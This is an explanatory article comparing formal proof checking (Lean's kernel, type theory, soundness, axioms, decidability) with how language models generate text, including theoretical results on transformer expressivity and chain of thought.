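# Formal verification and next-token prediction: whether they are different kinds of reasoning

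## Formal proofs, program verification and language models

Formal verification means proving, in a language precise enough for a machine to check, that a mathematical statement holds or that a program or piece of hardware behaves as intended. A large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities computed from the text so far. Mathematicians and programmers now use the two together, with a model writing a proof or a program and separate software checking it. One such proof, 17 million lines long, was of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day after its release in November 2026.

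People disagree about how deeply checkers and language models differ. Some hold that a checker works by logic and a model merely predicts. Others hold that prediction is only the form of a model's output and does not settle what kind of process produces it.

### Formal proofs and journal proofs

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms (formulas that can be used without proof), and inference rules for deriving new formulas from earlier ones. It is formal because anyone can apply the rules by looking only at the shape of the expressions. For example, the rule modus ponens lets one derive B from the formulas A and "if A then B". Applying it only requires comparing strings of symbols, whether A concerns prime numbers or train timetables. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, quote a 1933 lecture in which the logician Kurt Gödel said that such rules "refer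 only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning", and concluded that a machine could apply them.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check, line by line, whether a list is a proof. This check is useful only if the program is sound, meaning that it accepts only what follows from the axioms and rules.

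Proofs in journals and textbooks look different from formal proofs. To show that the square of an odd number is odd, a textbook proof can set n = 2k + 1, square it to get 4k² + 4k + 1, and stop there, since the reader can see that the result is one more than an even number. A formal proof has to start from a definition of "odd" (there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1), give the corresponding number for the square, 2k² + 2k, and justify each rearrangement by an axiom or an already proved lemma. According to Asperti and colleagues, the textbook type of argument rests on no fixed list of rules, and a reader judges each step by understanding it. They dislike the usual label "informal proof", which suggests something second-rate, and mention "prose proof" as an alternative. The boundary between the two types is not sharp. David Hilbert's axiomatic treatment of geometry sets out all its axioms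 and definitions, but its proofs are in ordinary prose.

Making every step explicit makes a proof much longer. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2) ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The formal proof that Claude produced over 11 days in August 2026 contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, by Anthropic's count. Some 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate, and much of the rest presumably proves results that Wiles could cite. Even so, nobody is going to read it through. Asperti and colleagues suggest that formal proofs may be reliable because their steps are small, rather than because a computer is involved. The computer is needed because there are far too many small steps for human memory and attention.

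Hardly anyone writes out such a proof unaided. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are programs in which a person or a model states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof, while the software fills in much of the detail. A small component called the kernel checks whether the finished proof establishes the theorem as formally stated, and this check alone determines whether the proof is accepted. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the claim a person has in mind.

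The same methods apply to programs. In a seminar for computer scientists, Jeremy Avigad describes formal methods as writing specifications for hardware, software or network protocols and verifying that the artefacts meet them. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. The specification for a sorting program might require that, for any input list, the output contains the same numbers and none is larger than the one after it. Verifying the program means proving that its code meets the specification. The proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) counts programs with specifications, along with the logics that mathematicians use, among the formal systems in which software can verify a model's reasoning.

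### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the fragments need not be meaningful. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". They also report that its predecessor, GPT-3, treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". They think this inconsistency largely explains why models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does so through a long series of arithmetic operations involving billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer.

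The software then picks one token. If it always takes the most probable one, the same prompt produces the same text every time. If it samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, repeated runs diverge. The software adds the new token to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation. In discussions of how models produce an argument, next-token prediction means this loop.

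Each new token depends on the ones before it, so text the model has already produced can serve as working memory. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. On a multiplication problem, it might contain the partial products, which the model can use to produce the final digits instead of getting from question to answer in a single pass.

"Next-token prediction" can also refer to a training method. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text. Asperti and colleagues use proofs to illustrate the later stages. Developers may show the model theorem statements paired with correct Lean proofs. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates proof attempts and a proof assistant rewards those that succeed. *Next Token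 Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) therefore proposes using the phrase only for pretraining. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) also insist on separating the training method from token-by-token output, because critics tend to blame the two interchangeably. A model trained on a proof assistant's feedback still writes one token at a time, but likelihood in human text was not the only thing that shaped its weights.

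### Whether prediction excludes reasoning

A 2026 article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* contrasts formal reasoning with "autoregressive next-word prediction", in which each word depends on the words already produced. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a Hindustan Times article on the Riemann Hypothesis proof, is blunter, calling Lean and Claude "fundamentally different beasts". It describes Claude as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's checker as formalistic and hyper-literal.

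*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) compares language models with definitions of reasoning in the research literature, which require logical and systematic thinking. Højer describes a model as a mapping from a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. If the text contains "if A then B" and "A", then B always follows in a formal system. A model can at best give B a probability close to one, and keep it there when someone rewords the premises without changing their logic. Training rewards matching the statistics of the data and enforces neither of these properties. Output that resembles reasoning therefore arises "without any guarantees of logical consistency". Højer also cites a finding that chains of thought can improve performance on certain tasks even when their content is invalid, which makes it harder to read them as arguments that lead to the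 answer.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, accept that current models reason deeply in mathematics and coding. They attribute this to the rigorous abstractions those fields already have, and say the approach generalises poorly to fields without them.

Those who reject the contrast accept the engineering in Højer's description. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), calls it "an engineering fact" that language models do next-token prediction, but finds it noteworthy that this suffices for reasoning problems the models have not seen before. Grzankowski and colleagues object to the word "just". They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain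 why the first is poor at describing how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to mention what each model has learned about the relations among tokens, since token-by-token assembly is only how the sentences get built. They also argue from function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers reworked it as one, and developers have likewise reworked language models, after pretraining, to answer questions. Both arguments show that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description, but not that the missing part is logic.

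Scott Alexander addresses the mechanism more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he calls the emphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels". Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing sums isn't thinking about either. He cites work by Anthropic researchers on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a clear case of next-token prediction. Claude represents the relevant quantities as helical structures in a six-dimensional space and compares them by, in effect, rotating them. This method resembles neither a lookup of which token usually follows another nor a proof.

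Under the heading *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, the web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the stronger claim that a system that can predict a physicist's novel answer, the first time it appears, must be able to do the physics. This conditional claim is hard to reject, but only experiments can show how often actual models meet its condition.

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some capacity because it only does next-token prediction. The inference needs a further premise, that no next-token predictor could have the capacity, and Højer's mapping does not establish it. A proof checker on a real computer also has finite memory and moves between finitely many states, so a description at that level does not distinguish it from a language model. If anything, theory suggests that a next-token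 predictor could check proofs. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a result that next-token predictors can approximate any efficiently computable function, and checking a fully written-out proof in a simple formal system is such a function. Højer says that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, although he reads recent evidence as unfavourable.

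The only part of his case that survives is that next-token prediction offers no guarantee, and his opponents do not claim that it does. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the lack of a guarantee with a lack of capacity. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe an optimist and a pessimist, and both can be right. The optimist points out that a good enough predictor can reproduce any distribution of texts token by token, while the pessimist worries about what minor imperfections do in practice.

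### Task, procedure and trust

The claim that formal reasoning and next-token prediction are "distinct" can mean several things, and writers often present evidence for one meaning as if it were relevant to the others.

The contrast between formal verification and next-token prediction can be a contrast between tasks. A checker receives a finished proof and accepts or rejects it, while a model usually receives only the theorem and has to find the proof. Finding a proof is usually harder than checking one, just as it is harder to find the factors of 8,633 than to confirm that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. If this is the only difference, it has little to do with language models in particular, since human mathematicians also find proofs by hunch and trial and check them afterwards. A fair comparison would give the model the checker's job, by asking it to apply stated rules, judge a proof or work out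 what a program does.

The remark may instead mean that the procedures differ, because a checker applies fixed rules and a model uses learned weights. A language model is also a program, and with the random choice switched off it is in principle as deterministic as any checker. But its fixed rules are for doing arithmetic with weights, and none of them is a rule of inference. If a model applies modus ponens, it does so because training happened to produce weights with that effect, and one then has to ask how reliably they have it and over how long an argument.

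The point may instead be about trust. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, contrasts the "rigorous mathematical basis" of formal methods with the "potentially unreliable and variable results" of generative AI. This contrast concerns how far people can rely on the output, and it would hold however the model worked internally. Trust of this kind also depends on the check rather than on the proof's origin. A checker gives the same verdict on a file whether a number theorist or a model wrote it. The grounds the Lean and Mathlib communities gave for their confidence in the Riemann Hypothesis proof did not include how Claude reasons.

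Two procedures can therefore be completely different and still produce results that are equally trustworthy once checked. A model might also follow the rules of inference exactly, but without a check, its reader would have no good way to tell that it had done so in a given case.

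## How a proof checker decides whether a proof is valid

Lean's kernel checks proofs by type checking, which programming languages have long used to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word. The kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the theorem. A simple example is the theorem that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

### Statements as types

An expression's type is the kind of thing it stands for. The number 10 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that doubles natural numbers has the type Nat → Nat, because it takes a natural number and returns another. Lean also treats statements as types. In an example from *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the statement ρ < 1 is a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a term whose type is the theorem.

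Each logical connective corresponds to a familiar way of constructing data. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q, so applying it to a proof of p is modus ponens. A proof of p ∧ q ("p and q") is an ordered pair of a proof of p and a proof of q. Logicians call this correspondence "propositions as types", or the Curry–Howard isomorphism.

The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes two ways to understand the correspondence between propositions and types, and Lean's kernel works the same way under both. To mathematicians with a constructive view of logic, a proposition is a description of the data that would prove it. Everyone else can regard the correspondence as a coding trick, in which the type is empty if the proposition is false and has a single element if it is true.

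### Checking "p and q implies q and p"

In Lean, the theorem and its proof fit on one line:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Prop is the type of all propositions. The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. The proof is a function that takes h, a proof of p ∧ q, and returns a pair containing h's two components in reverse order.

The kernel does not receive this line. Another part of Lean, the elaborator, first translates it into a fuller version. From the statement, it works out that h must have the type p ∧ q. It replaces the angle brackets with And.intro, the function that builds a proof of a conjunction, and replaces h.2 and h.1 with And.right and And.left, which extract the components. It also fills in the propositions that these functions take as arguments. The kernel then receives a name, a type and a term:

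```
name:  swap
type:  ∀ (p q : Prop), p ∧ q → q ∧ p
term:  fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
         And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers writing their own checkers, the kernel first checks that the name is new and that the stated type is a type with no undefined variables. Then it computes the type of the term, using rules that the guide's chapter *Type Inference* gives in pseudocode. When it reaches `fun`, it creates a fresh variable of the declared type and continues into the function body. It now has two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of p ∧ q.

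The proof checker has already accepted And.intro, And.left and And.right as part of Lean's library, so it only has to look up their types. For any propositions a and b, And.intro takes a proof of a and a proof of b and returns a proof of a ∧ b. And.left turns a proof of a ∧ b into a proof of a, and And.right turns it into a proof of b.

Everything else in this example is function application. The rule for it, in the notation of Carneiro's (2025) slides on Lean's type theory, is that if e₁ has type ∀x : α. β and e₂ has type α, then e₁ e₂ has type β[e₂/x], meaning β with e₂ in place of x. Before using the rule, the kernel computes the argument's type and tests whether it matches the type the function requires. If it does not, the check ends in an error.

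| Part of the term | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| h | p ∧ q | declared after `fun` |
| And.right p q h | q | And.right needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h is one |
| And.left p q h | p | And.left needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h is one |
| And.intro q p | q → p → q ∧ p | q and p take the places of a and b |
| And.intro q p (And.right p q h) | p → q ∧ p | the function needs a proof of q and gets one |
| And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h) | q ∧ p | the function needs a proof of p and gets one |

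The kernel then puts back the three variables it had opened, which gives the whole term the type ∀ (p q : Prop), p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This matches the stated theorem symbol for symbol, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Swapping the two components gives `fun h => ⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, for which the elaborator normally reports a type mismatch. If a faulty elaborator instead passed the term `And.intro q p (And.left p q h) (And.right p q h)` to the kernel, the kernel would reject it. `And.intro q p` takes a proof of `q` first, but the kernel would compute the type of `And.left p q h` as `p`, which doesn't match `q` because `p` and `q` are different variables.

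A different error could produce the term `And.intro p q (And.left p q h) (And.right p q h)`. Every application in it is correct, since the term is a valid proof that p ∧ q implies p ∧ q. The kernel rejects it only at the end, when it compares the computed type with the stated one and finds that they differ.

That final comparison can involve computation as well as matching symbols. *Definitional equality*, another chapter of the guide, describes it as a function that takes two expressions and returns true or false. For example, to prove 1 + 1 = 2, a user can offer the proof that any number equals itself, and the kernel computes 1 + 1 and finds the same number on both sides. Lean's terms omit these calculations, which keeps them much shorter than complete derivations, but the kernel then has to redo the calculations.

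No algorithm can decide in every case whether two expressions are equal in Lean's type theory, a result from Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis that *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reviews. Lean's kernel uses a narrower test, which can accept that α equals β and that β equals γ but fail to recognise that α equals γ. A correctly working kernel can therefore reject a proof that the theory allows, and the user then has to add an intermediate step. This is inconvenient, but it cannot cause the kernel to accept a false theorem.

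### Why the elaborator and tactics need no trust

People rarely write terms as explicit as the one above. They mostly use tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal, for example by splitting "q and p" into two goals. They apply tactics until no goals remain, and the tactics assemble the term. A tactic can be a large program that searches through thousands of possibilities, but nobody has to prove that it works correctly. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a large verification project in Lean, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

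Aesop, a library that helps Lean users generate proofs, is built partly on a definition that Lean's kernel would reject because it breaks the rules of the type theory. Aesop's developers marked the definition as unsafe, which keeps it out of proofs but allows it in the code that searches for them. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, users can still export the proofs that Aesop finds and check them without examining Aesop.

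Software without such a final check can wrongly report that a proof is finished. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the documentation for Peano Lab, a small teaching prover written in Python, describes a 2026 audit of a sibling project, Lambda Lab. Four defects together made Lambda Lab report a finished proof of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, when it had none. The program had relied on its tactics' own record of success. The developers fixed this by adding a separate check of the finished proof, and made that check compulsory in Peano Lab.

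The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel cannot check that the translated statement matches the original. A post in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, argues that a mistranslation is very unlikely to matter, because the wrong statement would have to be well formed and provable in the way the user expected. The second condition offers less protection when a model writes the proof, because there may be nobody who expects the proof to go a particular way. Errors in the statement as the user wrote it are much more common than mistranslations.

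### Stored proofs and theorem types

Lean and Rocq store a proof as a term and check it afterwards. Isabelle and HOL Light use an older design named after LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a data type in the programming language, and ordinary code can create a value of that type only by calling a small set of trusted functions. These functions take existing theorems and return new ones according to the rules of inference. HOL Light has ten such basic functions.

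Here, the proof that p ∧ q implies q ∧ p is a short program. It assumes p ∧ q, calls one function to extract q and another to extract p, combines the two into q ∧ p, and turns the assumption into the "if" part of an implication. Combining the parts in the wrong order yields the theorem that p ∧ q implies p ∧ q, which is true but isn't what the user wanted to prove. As long as the trusted functions are correct, no sequence of calls can produce a theorem that does not follow from the rules.

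Users trust an LCF theorem because of how the running program created it, and the program need not keep a record of the steps. A copy of the theorem in a text file is just a formula. A proof term, by contrast, is ordinary data that anyone can save, send to someone else and check again with a different program. Peano Lab's developers chose proof terms partly for this reason and partly because students can watch a term grow as they work. They also liked having a final check separate from the search. However, proof terms have to be stored, and they can be very large.

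Proof terms make it easy to satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. A system meets this criterion if every proof can be checked by a small program that people can inspect independently. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the benefit of such a program: "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search". Peano Lab's checker is 234 lines long. Lean's kernel has to do more, but it is small enough that other programmers have written their own versions.

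Neither design is automatically sound. A mistake in an LCF prover's trusted functions, or in the checker of a prover based on terms, would make the prover unsound. For example, Python, which Peano Lab uses, lets a piece of data redefine what it means to be equal to something else, so a malicious certificate could make itself count as equal to any theorem. Peano Lab's checker therefore accepts only the exact kinds of data that its rules mention. Both designs put the risk in a small amount of code, which people can inspect closely.

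### What soundness depends on

A sound checker accepts only what follows from the axioms and rules, but the axioms themselves may be false. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, distinguish a theory that proves falsehoods from a bug in the program that implements the theory, since either problem can occur without the other. Programmers have found and fixed such bugs in Lean's kernel.

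Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms on top of the basic rules. According to Lean's reference manual, they are as follows:

- propext: two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- Classical.choice: given that a type has at least one element, one can pick an element from it.
- Quot.sound: if a user groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the result, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when one treats them as the same fraction.

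Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. The list is empty for the proof that p and q implies q and p. It includes the axiom of choice for the law of excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or false, because Lean's library uses that axiom to prove the law. If somebody has left a gap in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of an argument, the list contains an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

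Users can also add axioms, and the kernel cannot check whether they are consistent. With False as an axiom, it will accept a proof that 2 = 5. Other inconsistencies are less obvious. Computer scientists often rely on a principle called parametricity, which says that a function that works for lists of every type cannot behave differently depending on what the lists contain. Adding one version of this principle to Lean's usual axioms leads to a contradiction, because excluded middle allows users to define a function that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves other lists unchanged, which parametricity rules out.

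The three standard axioms, which the manual describes as "known to be consistent", are known to be consistent only relative to another theory. Carneiro's thesis constructs a model of Lean's type theory in ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, together with the assumption that there are at least n strongly inaccessible cardinals for every finite n. A contradiction in Lean would therefore give a contradiction in this extended set theory. Strongly inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on sets cannot produce them from smaller sets, and ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Set theorists generally regard the assumption as mild.

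In a later paper, which Broekhoff reproduces, Carneiro notes that Lean 4 added features the thesis did not cover, so the proof in the thesis no longer applies directly to the current system, although other work deals with some of the changes.

Any proof that Lean's type theory is consistent has to rely on another theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Lean's type theory contains more than enough. A stronger theory can prove that Lean's is consistent, but then the stronger theory's own consistency is in question. Even a proof of Lean's consistency inside Lean would give no reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Kang and Kim point out that every proof in the theory relies on the same single unproved assumption. Mathematicians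 therefore do not take a new risk with each theorem, and they have spent about a century looking for contradictions in such theories.

For some theorems, the consistency of Lean's theory is enough to guarantee that a proved statement is true. Suppose the theory proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the conjecture was false. Some even number would then be a counterexample. The theory could confirm this by a finite calculation, so it would prove both the conjecture and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. The same argument works for any statement that a finite calculation could refute if it were false, and mathematicians have shown that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

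No single calculation could refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A consistent theory can prove false statements of this kind. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, even though it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

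Their main result is that Lean's type theory and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They state the result for infinitely many such cardinals, but their argument uses only finitely many at a time. A mathematician who accepts this set theory can therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Second-order arithmetic can express much of everyday mathematics, but not claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

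Bresolin and Mamino have used Lean to check half of the result, that Lean can prove whatever the set theory proves. The other half, that the set theory can prove whatever Lean proves, is the one a doubtful mathematician would care about, and so far it rests on a written proof and on Carneiro's model.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a fully written-out proof always finishes, because the proof has finitely many steps, but searching for a proof of a statement may never finish. A program could list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. It will eventually find a proof of the statement if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and nobody watching it run could tell whether it will ever find one.

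Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no cleverer method avoids this problem for every statement. Alan Turing's work of the same year helps explain why. For any computer program, we can write a formal statement that the program eventually stops. If it does stop, a record of its run provides a proof. If the theory proves no false statements of this sort, the statement is provable exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given statement is provable could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. According to Kang and Kim, later results remove the assumption about false statements and require only that the theory is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.

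Kang and Kim then ask whether good guesses would help. They consider a program that proposes candidate proofs, a checker that tests them, and a rule for when to give up. The proposer can be any computable procedure, including a language model with its random choices fixed in advance. When this system answers "yes", it is right, because it has found a proof. When it gives up and answers "no", it is wrong about infinitely many provable statements, however good the proposer is. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of correct answers for those cases would produce the algorithm that Church ruled out. A better proposer finds more proofs with a given amount of computation, but its failure to find one never shows that none exists.

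People can still settle particular questions. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and asked of each pair whether every operation that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second. No algorithm can answer this question for all possible laws, but they answered it for all 22,028,942 pairs of different laws on their list, proving or refuting each case in Lean.

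About 37 per cent of the implications are true, and logical shortcuts reduced the number that needed a direct proof to 10,657. The hardest refutation took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. When the participants considered only operations on finite sets, they could neither prove nor refute one implication and its mirror image, though they suspect the implication is false.

The project was able to accept contributions from many volunteers and several kinds of automated software because Lean checked everything, so moderators did not have to judge each argument or its contributor's competence. Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on the submitted type and term, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted, and its own code. In the example of p and q, it looked up types, substituted variables and compared expressions. None of these operations uses trained weights,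 and the kernel receives no information about who or what wrote the proof.

*Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a paper on programming language theory, has a Lean development that Claude Fable 5 first wrote from a draft report and that people and AI tools have since revised. It now has about 3,600 lines and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The researchers carefully compared the definitions and theorem statements in Lean with those in the paper, because the kernel could not check that they matched.

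Where a file comes from can still affect how much care people should take with the steps around the kernel's check. Building a Lean project runs the code it contains, and that code could tamper with the software or make a statement look different from what it is. In their guidance on validating proofs, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases, they recommend building the proof in an isolated environment, then checking the exported term outside it against a statement written separately by a trusted person.

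## What a next-token predictor can compute

Given a theorem, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including every possible Lean proof, valid or not. It builds this probability from its predictions for single tokens. If p is the prompt and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the tokens of the continuation, then

```
P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)
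```

where the vertical bar means "given". If the model gives the three tokens of a short continuation the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole continuation has probability 0.36. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including one that puts all its weight on valid proofs. Writing one token at a time therefore rules out no kind of output.

Pretraining minimizes a loss, the sum of −log P over the tokens that actually came next. In the example, the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the actual token, probability given to a wrong token that would ruin a proof counts the same as probability given to one that would merely swap "hence" for "thus". The model predicts each token from the true text up to that point, which is called teacher forcing.

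When the model generates text, the software draws each token rᵢ from the distribution P(· | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁). There is no true text to supply as context, so from the second token onwards the model continues its own output.

### Determinism and soundness

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a model computes its next-token probabilities deterministically. Only the draw from those probabilities is random, so randomness does not distinguish the model's computation from a checker's.

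If the software always picks the most likely token, the model gives the same proof of the same theorem every time, but this determinism is no reason to think the proof is correct. A faulty calculator might answer 16 to 7 + 8 every time. A random procedure can still be sound. A program that generates random Lean terms and prints only those the kernel accepts will hardly ever print anything interesting, but everything it prints is a valid proof.

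Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the text with the highest overall probability under the model. Suppose a proof can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete text has probability 0.3. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that text has probability 0.4. The software chooses A and therefore cannot produce the most likely text, which begins with B.

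Reducing randomness can also make a model loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), small transformers learned to search a graph from examples that wandered through it at random. When the useful step was hard to learn, they got stuck in loops at low temperature, a setting that nearly always selects the most likely token.

### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and a small network transforms the result. The numbers at the final position determine the probabilities for the next token. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that must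 run in sequence stays the same.

This is a handicap for some problems, such as working out where the first of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person follows the cup through one instruction at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) includes experiments on a task of this kind. Without intermediate steps, the models mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five answers.

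Theorists describe the limit in terms of circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length and a depth that does not grow.

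Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to average over many positions. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed. The result assumes that the model stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. With a constant number of bits, the model can solve even fewer problems. Unlimited precision would make it more powerful but is unrealistic.

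If standard conjectures hold, TC⁰ does not include the problems of following an arbitrary finite-state machine (the cups are an example) or deciding whether a network of one-way links has a route between two given points. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit also applies only to solving a problem for inputs of every length, so a particular model might handle all lists of up to fifty instructions and fail only on longer ones.

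Checking a fully written-out proof may be one of the easier tasks for a next-token predictor. If each line names the rule and the earlier lines it uses, a checker can examine all the lines at the same time, because whether line 40 follows from lines 12 and 31 does not depend on whether line 12 is justified. Lean proofs are harder to check in parallel because the kernel has to redo calculations that the proof term omits, and these can involve many sequential steps.

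### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next instruction, so each pass has little to compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this helps for chains of different lengths. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

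| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

A transformer that runs for polynomially many passes can solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve nothing outside P because an ordinary computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time, and polynomially many passes still take polynomial time. To show that it can solve everything in P, Merrill and Sabharwal describe weights that make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape.

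For each step of the Turing machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the past moves to get that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. Since a program can check fully written-out proofs in polynomial time, some transformer can check them without error if it has room to write out every step.

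The construction assumes an idealised form of attention. Real models use softmax, a formula that gives every position at least a little weight, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers average only over the positions with the highest score. Their transformers also need precision that grows with the length of the text, and two smaller changes to the standard design, which hide the current token from attention and let a layer normalise a selected part of its input. Polynomial chains can be very long. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens and n³ is a billion, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for that many passes is "likely intractable in practice".

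Later work removes some of these idealisations. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if attention can depend on the distance between tokens. But their construction needs exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*.

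Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction uses softmax and low precision, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the machine's. However, no single model covers runs of every length, because the number and width of the layers must grow with the logarithm of the permitted number of steps. This growth is slow, and they calculate that a common 16-bit number format would suffice for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also analyse models that periodically write a summary and continue from the summary alone. The text the model reads then needs to hold only the machine's current memory, not the whole history of the run.

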